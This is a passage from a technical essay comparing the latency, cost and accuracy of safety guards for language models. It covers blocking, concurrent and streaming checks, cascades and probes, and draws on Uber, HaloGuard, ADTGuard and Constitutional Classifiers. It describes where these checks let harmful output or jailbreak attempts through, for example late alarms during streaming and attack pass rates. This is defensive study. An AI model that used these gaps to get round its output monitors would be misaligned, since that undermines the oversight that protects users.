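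Finally, the guard model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain many alternative sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few for each token, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Prefill time depends mainly on the amount of arithmetic per token, so the model can process a prompt at roughly the speed of a much smaller one. Uber still has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory, and stores them as 8-bit numbers to save space and time.

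### Smaller models were not always faster

Uber compared five models as guards for one of its assistants. Three sets of harmless requests showed how often each model would let legitimate customers through, and a set of generic attacks showed how often it would let an attacker through:

| Model | Harmless requests approved | Attacks approved | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
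| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B (8-bit) | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (8-bit, deployed) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |

The smallest model was the fastest, but it would have turned away between a third and a half of legitimate requests. Saving 14 ms per call couldn't make up for that, because a false alarm from a blocking check stops a customer, while one from a background monitor may only waste a reviewer's time. The 7B and 8B models were less accurate than the deployed one on harmless requests, and they were also slower because they use all their parameters for every token.

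The deployed model also approved more attacks than any of the others, 15 per cent of the generic set. Qwen3-VL-30B approved less than half as many and still passed at least 96 per cent of harmless requests, but its median latency of 150 ms was over the limit. The limit therefore affected how many attacks got through as well as how long customers waited. With the refined list, the deployed model caught 97 per cent of attacks on the researchers' own benchmark, so the 15 per cent doesn't describe the finished system. Pal and colleagues put the share of bad interactions that the guard allows in production at under 2 per cent.

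### What the load test measured

Pal and colleagues then tested the guard on a single accelerator at 5 to 50 calls a second. Median latency stayed between 19 and 25 ms, and the P90 between 57 and 61 ms. The P99 rose from 77 ms at 5 calls a second to 104 ms at 50, crossing 100 ms at 30 calls a second. Uber's target applies to the P90, so the guard met it at every rate tested. The accelerator was never more than 65 per cent busy. If every customer turn needs both checks, 50 calls a second is enough for 25 turns a second.

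The P90 was more than twice the median even at the lightest load. Five calls a second at about 20 ms each would occupy the accelerator for only a tenth of the time, so queueing can't explain much of the gap. Differences in prompt length and in how much of each prompt was already cached are more likely causes. Queueing adds more delay as traffic grows.

These times cover only the model call, not the network or the rest of the application, and the cap on prompt length had already removed the longest inputs. Pal and colleagues don't name the accelerator or compare the assistant's response times with the guard on and off. The test shows that the guard model is fast enough to meet its target, but customers wait somewhat longer than these figures suggest.

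The paper also doesn't explain why the same model had a median of 95 ms in the comparison of models and only 19 to 25 ms in the load test. It does mention that Uber's new serving system cut the latency of guard calls by about 30 per cent. If the comparison used the old system, the change would bring 95 ms down to about 67 ms, leaving more than 40 ms unexplained. Network time in the earlier test, or less reuse of the shared opening, could account for the rest. The 95 ms figure is best used for ranking the five models. A guard with a median of 95 ms would be unlikely to have a P90 under 100 ms, so the load test is better evidence that Uber meets its target.

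### Verdict first, explanation later

Some organisations need a reason for each refusal, perhaps for an auditor or a customer who complains. A one-token verdict doesn't include a reason, and a written explanation takes many tokens. In *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), the guard writes its label first. The software acts as soon as the label is complete, while the guard continues writing an explanation for the log.

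Protect is built on Gemma 3n, a small Google model designed to run on personal devices. On 1,024 texts, it took a median of 65 ms to produce the label (P99 77 ms) and 653 ms to finish the explanation (P99 1,100 ms). The tables with these times don't name the hardware. Protect writes the label first, so a user whose request passes doesn't wait for the explanation, which cuts the median wait by nearly 600 ms. Labels took longer for images and audio, with medians of 107 ms and 105 ms, and the P99 for audio was 381 ms.

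Avinash and colleagues trained some versions of Protect to reason before choosing a label and others to give the label first. They tested four categories: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). In each category, a version that gave its label first was best at detecting violations in text, as measured by F1, which falls when a guard misses violations or raises false alarms. For privacy, the version that reasoned first scored 61, compared with 69 for a label alone and 75 for a label followed by an explanation. The privacy test contained only 121 violations, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the results give no support to the idea that a blocking guard must reason before it chooses a label.

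The researchers also compared Protect with two other guard models on a single H100, limiting each to two output tokens:

| Guard | Median | P99 | Slowest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 26 ms | 70 ms | 89 ms |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 22 ms | 51 ms | 110 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 28 ms | 61 ms | 138 ms |

Protect had the highest P99 latency. Avinash and colleagues emphasise that it also had the lowest maximum, but a maximum is a single request. The median latencies are within 7 ms of each other despite the guards' different sizes, partly because their instructions differ in length, which changes how much input each has to process. Two tokens are almost certainly too few for Protect's label and closing tag, so the 26 ms here is closer to the prefill time than to the time needed for a usable verdict.

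Protect also has a separate set of trained weights for each category, so a text that needs all four checks would have to go through the model four times. This would take about 260 ms at the median latency if the checks ran one after another.

Users have to wait when a blocking check is slow, so the spread of its times matters as well as the median. Protect's P99 latency for a text label is only 1.2 times its median. The ratio is about 4 for Uber's guard and 8 for *Reflex-Guard* with its logistic regression classifier, though the latter has a lower median than Protect. The three tests used different hardware and prompts, but they show that a check with a low median can still have unpredictable latency.

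### A check on the phone itself

A guard can avoid the network by running on the user's device. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard deployed on phones, in front of a small language model on the same phone. The guard is a 15-million-parameter classifier that decides whether the language model should answer a prompt.

The check was timed on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, using two sets of harmful prompts and three ways of wording them. The averages ranged from about 105 to 157 ms, and the overall average was about 135 ms. The Samsung was the fastest on one of the two sets, although it is the oldest of the three phones. Times for individual prompts varied much more, and some reached 480 ms on the Pixel.

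Uber's guard model has 2,000 times as many parameters as LiteLMGuard, yet its median latency in the load test was less than a fifth of LiteLMGuard's average. Server hardware accounts for much of that difference. The comparison slightly favors Uber's model because its figure omits network time, which a guard on the phone avoids. A guard on the phone also keeps the user's prompt private.

Nakka and colleagues describe 135 ms as negligible. They recorded the time just before and just after the guard ran, so the figure is the guard's running time and doesn't show how much longer a user waited for an answer. They tested only harmful prompts, but this matters less than it would for some guards, because a classifier that reads each prompt once should take about as long to pass it as to refuse it.

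### The loss of streaming

The main objection to a blocking output check is that the user can't read the answer while the model is writing it, and a fast guard doesn't solve this. In the handbook example with full buffering, the output check takes only 42 ms of the employee's 7.9-second wait, so even an instant check wouldn't noticeably shorten the wait.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o through NVIDIA's guardrail service. The first text arrived after a median of 0.52 seconds with streaming on and 3.61 seconds with it off. NVIDIA calls its timing script "very basic", but the gap is too wide to be due to chance in 20 requests. However, the streaming run used a setting that shows each chunk of text to the user before checking it, so the 0.52-second figure doesn't show how fast a system could stream checked text.

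A server can combine blocking with streaming by holding each chunk of the answer until it passes a check, as AWS does by default. Suppose the handbook assistant released its answer in 20-token chunks and each check took 42 ms. The first token would be ready at 399 ms, the next 19 would take 950 ms, and the check would finish at 1,391 ms. The employee would start reading six and a half seconds sooner than with full buffering, and she would see only text that had passed a check.

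The benefit of checking an answer in chunks depends on their size. NVIDIA's default chunk is 200 tokens, so a model writing a 150-token answer would finish before filling the first one, and the user would wait as long as with full buffering. Smaller chunks appear sooner but give the guard less context. By default, NVIDIA also includes 50 tokens of earlier text with each chunk, which helps catch a forbidden phrase that spans two chunks. The extra text doesn't help when the opening of an answer looks innocent and becomes harmful only once the ending is known. Checking by chunk guarantees that every piece has passed, but by the time the guard can judge the whole answer, the user has read most of it.

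Some checks have to finish before the user sees the text. Masking a phone number, for example, is no use once the user has seen it. AWS doesn't offer masking of sensitive information in its asynchronous mode, which sends text before scanning it.

OpenAI's guardrail library uses full blocking by default, withholding output until its checks finish. Its documentation, *Streaming vs Blocking*, recommends this setting where compliance is critical. It suggests streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, but warns that forbidden content may appear briefly before a check catches it. Even when streaming, the library finishes its input checks before the user sees any output.

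How much an operator loses by withholding the whole answer until it is checked depends mostly on the answer's length. At 50 ms per token, a 40-token reply takes about two seconds to generate, and many customers of a support assistant might not mind the wait. A 600-token explanation would stay hidden for half a minute. Streaming matters less when the assistant spends most of its time calling tools, since there is no answer to show until the calls finish. It makes no difference when the output goes to another program that needs the complete text before it can start.

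## Checks that run while the model is answering

With a blocking input check, the language model doesn't start on the request until the check finishes. With a concurrent check, the software sends the request to the guard and the model at the same time, holds back the model's output until the guard allows the request, and cancels the answer if the guard rejects it. The user usually waits less than with a blocking check. Output checks can overlap in a similar way, with the guard checking one part of the answer while the model writes the next.

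The best argument for running checks concurrently with generation is that operators can get much of the speed benefit without showing anyone unchecked text. Some systems hold the text until the verdict arrives, while others show it earlier. "Asynchronous" can mean either, and one of the main objections to concurrent checks applies mostly to systems that show text early.

### How much of an input check the model can hide

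Suppose an input check takes *g* and the model takes *f* to produce its first token, with both starting when the request arrives. With a blocking check, the first token appears at *g* + *f*. With a concurrent check, it appears as soon as both have finished, so the check adds

added delay = max(0, *g* − *f*)

If the model takes 200 ms to produce its first token, a fast guard and a slow one compare like this:

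| Guard's time | First token, blocking check | First token, concurrent check | Added by the concurrent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 260 ms | 200 ms | 0 ms |
| 500 ms | 700 ms | 500 ms | 300 ms |

These figures are illustrative. Concurrency saves the smaller of the guard's running time, *g*, and the model's time to first word, *f*, which is 60 ms for the fast guard and 200 ms for the slow one. A guard that reasons for five seconds would still add 4.8 seconds to the wait for the first word.

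A check that runs alongside the model delays the start of the answer but not the end, because the model keeps generating while the guard works. At 50 ms per token, the model has seven tokens ready when the 500 ms check finishes. The software releases those seven at once, and the rest arrive at the usual pace. A blocking check would delay both the first word and the last by 500 ms.

The guard has even more time when the assistant looks up documents before answering. In the handbook example, the 14 ms of input checks would finish before the software had converted the employee's question into an embedding. The language model wouldn't have started, so rejecting the question would waste almost no computation.

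The added delay varies between requests because both the guard's time and the model's time vary. If a model always took 200 ms to produce its first token, *Reflex-Guard*'s logistic regression classifier would add nothing at its median of 41 ms but 126 ms at its P99 of 326 ms. In Gaikwad's example figures for caching, TTFT is 312 ms with the cache off and 98 ms with it warm. A 200 ms guard would add nothing in the first case and 102 ms in the second, although the user would still get the first word sooner with the cache. The formula therefore has to be applied to each request rather than to medians.

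The formula also assumes that the guard doesn't slow the model down. If they share a processor, both may take longer, so the operator needs to time them while they run together. The guard also must not change the input. If it masks a phone number in the request, the model has already started reading the unmasked version. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* also warns that when several input checks run at once and one of them changes the input, the result can depend on the order in which they run.

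### Checking the answer in pieces

Suppose the software checks an answer in chunks of *n* tokens while the model carries on writing. If the model takes *d* per token and each check takes *c*, the first text appears at

*f* + (*n* − 1)*d* + *c*

Later chunks arrive on schedule as long as *c* is no more than *nd*, because the guard then finishes each chunk by the time the next one is ready. The answer ends only *c* later than it would have without the guard. This explains why overlapping worked up to 160 tokens a second in Yu and colleagues' simulation. At that speed, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 ms to write, much longer than the 36 ms check. At 320 tokens a second, the chunk takes 31 ms, and the guard falls about 5 ms further behind with every chunk.

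The best chunk size depends on how many guard calls an operator can handle. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the manual for a gateway that passes answers to Amazon's guardrails, gives an example buffer of 50 tokens. According to the manual, smaller buffers reject bad text sooner but need more calls. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks. English text averages roughly four characters per token. At 50 ms per token, the model would fill Amazon's 50 characters in about 0.6 seconds and Kong's 50 tokens in 2.5 seconds.

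Frequent checks can also make the guard read the same text many times. If it rereads the whole answer so far to judge each new piece, a 150-token answer checked in ten-token chunks makes it read 1,200 tokens in total. Checking after every token would raise that to 11,325. A guard designed for token-by-token checking avoids this by keeping its earlier computations in memory and processing only the new token.

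*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the user's prompt once, then reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the guard gives the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It doesn't write a label, because generating one after every token would multiply the computation. The software stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70.

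On an idle H100, with a prompt and instructions totalling 512 tokens, HaloGuard took 22.2 ms to process one new token from a single answer and 23.7 ms to process one from each of 64 answers at once. The times are close because, with one answer, the guard spends most of each step launching small programs on the processor rather than doing arithmetic. Lenin and colleagues expect CUDA graphs, a standard optimisation, to cut the single-answer time substantially, but they haven't applied it. The time per step also barely changes as an answer gets longer, from 22.6 ms after 128 tokens to 22.8 ms after 1,024, because three quarters of the guard's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing record of everything processed so far.

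Lenin and colleagues also express the overhead as 0.37 ms per token per stream, which is 23.7 ms divided by 64. This figure is each answer's share of the processor's time, but scoring still delays every token by 23.7 ms.

HaloGuard scores one token while the main model writes the next, so it delays the text only when its step takes longer than the model's. The handbook assistant takes 50 ms per token, more than the guard needs. With HaloGuard as the only check, the employee would see the first word at about 409 ms instead of 385 and the end of the answer at 7,859 ms instead of 7,835. These are estimates from step times. Lenin and colleagues timed the guard alone and didn't compare a model's response times with and without it.

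### Why some of the delay remains

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ADTGuard*, and their guard slowed the answer by about an eighth. ADTGuard is a probe, a small classifier that attaches to the language model it protects and reads that model's internal states. It has about 16 million parameters. For each token, it picks four of the model's layers to read and updates a running estimate of risk.

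The test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an Nvidia A800, a data-centre processor older than the H100. Each processor handled one request at a time. The researchers ran 20 harmless prompts repeatedly with and without the guard, paired runs on the same processor and discarded the warm-up requests. They let the guard make every decision but kept its alarms from stopping the answer, so both runs in each pair produced identical tokens.

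With 1,024 output tokens, the averages were:

| Prompt length | First token, without → with | Time per output token, without → with | Total, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 24.7 → 46.3 ms | 18.5 → 20.8 ms | 18.95 → 21.35 s |
| 1,000 tokens | 103.5 → 127.2 ms | 18.8 → 21.1 ms | 19.32 → 21.71 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 202.8 → 228.3 ms | 19.2 → 21.5 ms | 19.84 → 22.23 s |

For the 1,000-token prompts, the total rose by 12.36 per cent, or 2.33 ms per token. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.32 to 2.34 ms, so chance can't explain the increase. The times include the software's wait for each verdict, but not the time spent on the network or on converting text into tokens.

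In Wei and colleagues' test, ADTGuard added its full checking time, about 2.3 ms, to every token. The guard needs the model's internal states, so it can check a token only after the model has processed it. The model and the guard ran on the same processor without overlap, so the model waited during each check. The design also withholds each token until the guard has checked it. Software that let the model start its next step during the check might hide some of the delay, but the two would be competing for one processor.

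ADTGuard delays the first token by about 24 ms, ten times the delay on later tokens. Most of this comes from an extra pass through the model, which takes about 19 ms. The model computes its internal states for a token only when it processes that token to generate the next one, so ADTGuard can't score the first token until that pass is done.

Few readers would notice the slowdown from about 53 tokens a second to 47, because both speeds are much faster than most people read. The added time matters more to an operator who pays for the processor.

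A separate guard like HaloGuard can avoid slowing the main model, but it can fall behind a fast one. Suppose a guard that needs 23.7 ms per token follows a model that writes one every 18.8 ms. The guard loses 4.9 ms on each token, so after 1,024 tokens it is about 5 seconds behind. If the software withholds unchecked text, the user gets the last word 5 seconds late. If it shows text immediately, the guard is judging words that the user saw 5 seconds ago. (This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different systems. The 23.7 ms is HaloGuard's step on an H100 and the 18.8 ms is Qwen3-8B's on an A800.)

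The guard can catch up by checking all the tokens that arrived during its previous step together, usually one or two. If a two-token step also takes about 24 ms, the delay never builds up. A token waits at most one step for the guard to become free and another for its own check, or about 47 ms. That step time seems plausible for HaloGuard because its step time grew little between one answer and 64. But that test took one token from each answer, and Lenin and colleagues give no times for several tokens from the same answer.

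### Zero delay under encryption

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee et al., 2026) reports that running the guard at the same time as the language model completely removed the guard's added delay, although in an unusual setting. The system used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the server runs both the model and the guard without being able to read the prompt, the answer or the guard's verdict.

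Min and colleagues tested three guards, running the language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on one Nvidia H200 and the guard on another. Llama Guard reads the prompt independently, while JBShield and GradSafe use internal signals from the language model. All three finished before the model had written its 200 tokens. The server released the answer only after the model had finished, so the guards added nothing to the response time.

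The guards had until the end of generation to finish, rather than only until the first token. The added delay in this design is max(0, *g* − *T*), where *T* is the time the model takes to complete its answer. Min and colleagues don't give *T* in seconds, but they call latency "a critical bottleneck" in encrypted inference. An ordinary assistant that streams its answer gives an input guard a fraction of a second, so the zero added delay may not carry over. It would carry over to an assistant that already holds back its whole answer for an output check. With full buffering, the handbook assistant could run a seven-second input check alongside the model without making the employee wait any longer.

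The guards still use a lot of hardware. Running Llama Guard separately took about 140 GiB of extra memory. Packing it into the same encrypted data as the language model avoided this but cut the number of requests the system could handle together from 16 to eight. JBShield needed only about 5 GiB, but attacks succeeded 11.0 per cent of the time with or without it. Llama Guard reduced that to 7.1 per cent. Since the server can't read the encrypted verdict, it also has to generate the whole answer to a rejected request before the verdict replaces it with a refusal.

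Min and colleagues left out guards that inspect the finished answer, because these guards can't start until the model stops and would add their full running time to the wait.

### What the cloud services offer

By default, Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI hold text back while they check it, but both offer an asynchronous mode that sends text without waiting.

Amazon's default, synchronous mode scans each chunk before releasing it. AWS says this introduces "some latency", without giving a figure, but also makes the mode more accurate than the asynchronous one.

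Azure works in much the same way. By default, it fills a buffer, runs its filters and releases the text as a block, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Some developers have taken this for a fault. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, describes streaming that is slow and arrives "in big chunks". It relays users' suggestion to switch to Azure's Asynchronous Filter. This makes the text flow smoothly but also changes when the safety check happens, which developers who only want to fix a jerky display may not realise.

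With the Asynchronous Filter, Azure sends each token immediately and runs its filters in the background. It sends a warning as soon as it has one, and guarantees it within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or 12.5 seconds of output at 50 ms per token. The employee's 150-token answer is only about 600 characters long, so all of it could be on her screen before the warning is due.

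Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Customers had to apply for approval when Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous option, but any customer can now turn it on.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the `runInParallel` setting controls whether input checks run at the same time as the model. It is on by default, and OpenAI recommends it when low latency matters more than avoiding "speculative work", which the system may have to throw away.

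None of these pages gives response times with each mode on and off. Microsoft's "zero latency" refers to a design in which no text waits for a filter, rather than to a measurement.

### Text that the user has already seen

The most obvious objection to asynchronous checks is that users may read a bad answer before it is flagged. Microsoft strongly advises developers who use its asynchronous mode to act on the late warnings, for instance by redacting text that is already on the screen. Redaction limits how long the text stays visible, but it only works if the developer controls the display. It doesn't help if a voice assistant has already spoken the words or a program has already used them. Text that Azure flags late as copyrighted also might not qualify for Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims.

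Withholding each token or chunk until it passes a check addresses most of this objection but adds a short delay, and harm that builds up gradually can still get through. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for euphemistic ways to mock someone's weight. ADTGuard checked every token before release but raised its first alarm at token 105, after the user had seen four of the ten taunts. It stopped the other six, whereas a check on the complete answer might have stopped all ten. The researchers chose this case to show the guard working, so it doesn't indicate how often late alarms occur.

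If a check stops an answer after the user has seen part of it, how much damage it prevents depends on the type of harm. Cutting off weapon instructions before the essential step prevents most of the damage, but once a customer's home address has appeared, stopping the answer is too late to prevent its disclosure.

A guard that checks unfinished text can also stop a safe answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a dangerous recipe. Acting too early would cut off the overview, while waiting may let part of the recipe through. Across six English benchmarks, HaloGuard wrongly flagged 912 of roughly 6,400 safe answers, or about 14 per cent. The rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, because the benchmarks concentrate on sensitive subjects. HaloGuard also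 missed 30 per cent of the harmful answers on one of the benchmarks, WildGuardTest.

A guard can check partial answers without becoming less accurate overall. HaloGuard's average F1 on those benchmarks was 83.6, level with the best guard that reads the complete answer first. Lenin and colleagues chose its alarm thresholds on the same benchmarks, but the score fell only to 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other.

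A guard can score well and still have a timing problem. Before extra training, HaloGuard based its classifications mostly on the prompt rather than the answer. Given a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, it classified both correctly only 13.9 per cent of the time. Such a guard would stop many harmful answers at the first word, but it would be acting as an input check and would also stop good answers to the same questions. Wei and colleagues also point out that their main score counts an alarm anywhere in a harmful answer as a success, however late. The score therefore doesn't show how much harmful text users see before the guard stops an answer, which matters when choosing a streaming guard.

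### Tool calls made before the verdict

Pal and colleagues' case for waiting is strongest when the assistant can send emails or move money, because withholding its text doesn't undo an action it has already taken.

The model can read the request and write a tool call while the input check runs, as long as the software doesn't execute the call until the check finishes. If the model takes 1.5 seconds to write the call and the check takes half a second, the verdict arrives a second before the call is ready, so this restriction adds no delay. Without it, a model that calls a tool almost immediately could act before a slow check had finished.

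Checking the original request may not be enough, because a harmless request can still lead to a dangerous tool call. The Agents SDK lets developers attach a check to a tool, which runs before every call and can reject it. The check can't start until the model has written the call's arguments, so the call has to wait for it. These checks don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

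For the most sensitive actions, OpenAI recommends pausing for a person's approval. The software saves the state of the task and resumes it perhaps minutes or hours later, so saving a few milliseconds on the input check makes no difference. Token-by-token guards can miss these actions. HaloGuard, for example, examines a tool call only if it appears as text in the answer.

Letting read-only tools run early can leak private information. A web search changes nothing on the company's own systems, but it sends the search terms to an outside site. Operators should limit early calls to tools that neither change anything nor send data outside the company.

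### Work thrown away on blocked requests

A concurrent check also wastes some computation, because the model starts answering requests that the guard then rejects. The waste is usually small if the software cancels those requests promptly. Suppose the guard takes 500 ms and blocks 5 per cent of requests, and the model needs 7.65 seconds for a complete answer. Out of 100 requests, the model spends 2.5 seconds on the five that the guard blocks and about 727 seconds on the other 95, so about a third of one per cent of its work is wasted. If the software hides rejected answers but lets the model finish writing them, the waste rises to about 5 per cent.

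A fast check that blocks the model from starting can cost less overall when requests are expensive to start. If the check runs alongside the model instead, the model may process an attacker's very long prompt before the guard rejects it, or an agent may begin several paid searches. A blocking check adds little delay if it takes only 10 or 20 ms.

A customer who rents a model may pay for the discarded work. When Azure's filter stops an answer partway through, Microsoft charges for the prompt and the tokens generated up to that point. This applies in both streaming modes, so an operator who switches back to the default mode to avoid showing unchecked text still pays for answers that the filter cuts off.

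## Longer checks for suspicious requests only

Blocking and concurrent guards apply the same check to every request, whereas a cascade runs a fast check first and uses a slower, more accurate one only for requests that the fast check flags or can't settle. Most questions to an assistant are harmless, like the employee's about parental leave, and a slow check on all of them would mostly confirm that. If only a few per cent of requests need the slow check, an operator can use one that would be too slow to run on everything.

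Suppose the cheap check takes *c*₁, the slow check takes *c*₂ and the cascade escalates a share *s* of requests. A request that passes the cheap check takes *c*₁, and an escalated one takes *c*₁ + *c*₂, so the mean is

(1 − *s*)*c*₁ + *s*(*c*₁ + *c*₂) = *c*₁ + *sc*₂

If a fast check takes 10 ms (*c*₁), a slow check takes 2 seconds (*c*₂) and 5.5 per cent of requests are escalated (*s*), the mean checking time is *c*₁ + *sc*₂ = 10 + 110 = 120 ms. The slow check alone would take 2,000 ms. The same formula works for money or processor time. A cascade reduces the mean only if *c*₁ is smaller than (1 − *s*)*c*₂.

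### A cascade slower than its slow check

*COGNIT-Guard* fails that condition. Its first check is a statistical classifier, and its second, more accurate check is a model with 322 million parameters running on a Huawei Ascend 910C AI chip. In a live test of 130 queries, the first check settled 123 and escalated the other seven, or 5.4 per cent. The cascade averaged 41.63 ms per query. The accurate model takes 21.77 ms when it runs alone, so sending every query to it would have been nearly twice as fast.

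The shorter check takes 38.91 ms because the software must split the text into words and compare it with stored examples before the classifier can run. The classifier itself takes only 10.5 ms. The paper also reports a mean of 14.27 ms for the cascade, but that figure comes from an offline test that counts only the models' computation.

This cascade keeps 95 per cent of queries off the AI chip, which is useful if chips are scarce, but it doesn't make any answer arrive sooner. An operator whose accurate guard is already fast has little to gain from a cascade. This probably applies to the guard that Pal and colleagues describe, which has a median latency of 19 to 25 ms per call.

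### Whether faster checks are less accurate

The argument for cascades also assumes that the slow check is the better one. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 guardrail configurations on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts, some of which resemble harmful ones. Their conclusion is that no guardrail is best at safety, usability and speed together. The table shows seven of the 22, with the published F1 scores averaged over each group of five test sets:

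| Guardrail | Mean time on attacks | Average F1, attacks | Average F1, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.05 s | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Azure's service | 0.07 s | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Amazon Bedrock's service | 0.20 s | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.42 s | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 1.86 s | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple prompt | 2.20 s | 0.87 | 0.94 |
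| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 8.59 s | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Speed is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different guardrail products. Two services that answer in under a tenth of a second have the highest and lowest attack scores of all 22 configurations. The highest score is Enkrypt AI's, but the company employs the researchers, who also assembled some of the test sets, so that result needs independent confirmation. In Uber's comparison of guard models, too, a slower model could be less accurate than a faster one.

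The trade-off is clearer when the same model spends longer on its verdict. Kumar and colleagues gave four general-purpose models a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the simple prompt, the reasoning prompt raised every model's average score on attacks and lowered its score on harmless prompts. Some of the apparent improvement in detection therefore comes from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the detailed prompt scored higher on attacks than the reasoning prompt and took less than a third of the time.

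The models are old, and the times for hosted services depend on the network as well as the guardrail. The comparison is still a good reason to test the slow check before building a cascade around it. The test should use the requests that the fast check would escalate, since a guard can score well overall and still do badly on hard cases.

### From 23.7 per cent to almost nothing

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a cascade's overhead, starting with a system that wasn't a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this first system, which had one classifier on the input to a Claude model and another on its output. Both were language models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier scored the answer at every token, so the model could keep streaming. The guarded system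 refused over 95 per cent of attempts to get forbidden chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent and refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both drawbacks. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. Like ADTGuard, it reads the protected model's internal states, but it is far simpler.

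| System | Compute for the guard, relative to the first row | Traffic escalated | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | no cascade | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | no cascade | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

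The mean-cost formula explains much of this. In the cascade with two classifiers, the small one costs about a third as much as the large one. With *c*₂ set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, because it runs on every request. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little, while a first stage that cost almost nothing could remove most of the total cost.

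Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows. A newer, more efficient large classifier would have cut it by a factor of 3 without any cascade, and using the cascade to select requests contributed the remaining factor of 1.8.

Multiplying 23.7 per cent by 3.5 per cent does not show how much the guard now adds to the cost of running the model, because the system in the first row is a later version of the 2025 design that uses different thresholds and protects a different model. The later version's refusal rate was 0.073 per cent, far below the 0.38-point increase in the original paper.

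### Why a probe costs so little

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. With *a* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, the estimated probability of harm is

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway to write its answer, so the only extra work is one multiplication and one addition per activation.

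Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a probe needs on a model with 27 billion parameters, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, because it has to process the text separately and uses every parameter roughly twice per token. The guard therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

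A single token can produce a misleading spike in the probe's score, so the system uses a running average over recent tokens, which requires storing only one number. When the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two classifiers agreed more often, so pairing them improved detection less.

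A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company renting a model through an API doesn't have. It also can't score a request until the model has begun processing it, so it can't avoid the prefill computation as a blocking input check can.

A single probe can also stop early. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one that starts with a linear score and adds more complex terms only while the result is uncertain, stopping once the score is close to 0 or 1. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) proposes a more conventional arrangement, in which a guard with 0.8 billion parameters checks all traffic and one with 4 billion checks borderline cases.

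These designs use two different escalation rules. *Beyond Linear Probes* escalates uncertain cases, so it quickly refuses obviously harmful requests. Anthropic's system escalates any request with a high enough score, even when the probe gives high confidence of harm, and the classifier helps decide whether to refuse. Escalating every suspicious request takes longer on real attacks but protects harmless users when the first check is confidently wrong.

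### Less compute can mean more waiting

The 23.7 per cent and 3.5 per cent figures measure compute, not how long anyone waited. Sharma and colleagues list compute overhead, latency and time to first token as separate things a deployable guard has to control. The final system's escalation and refusal rates come from a month in shadow mode on real traffic in December 2025.

A guard that uses more compute can cause less delay. Suppose the handbook assistant's model spends 7.65 seconds on an answer, and an operator is choosing between two guards:

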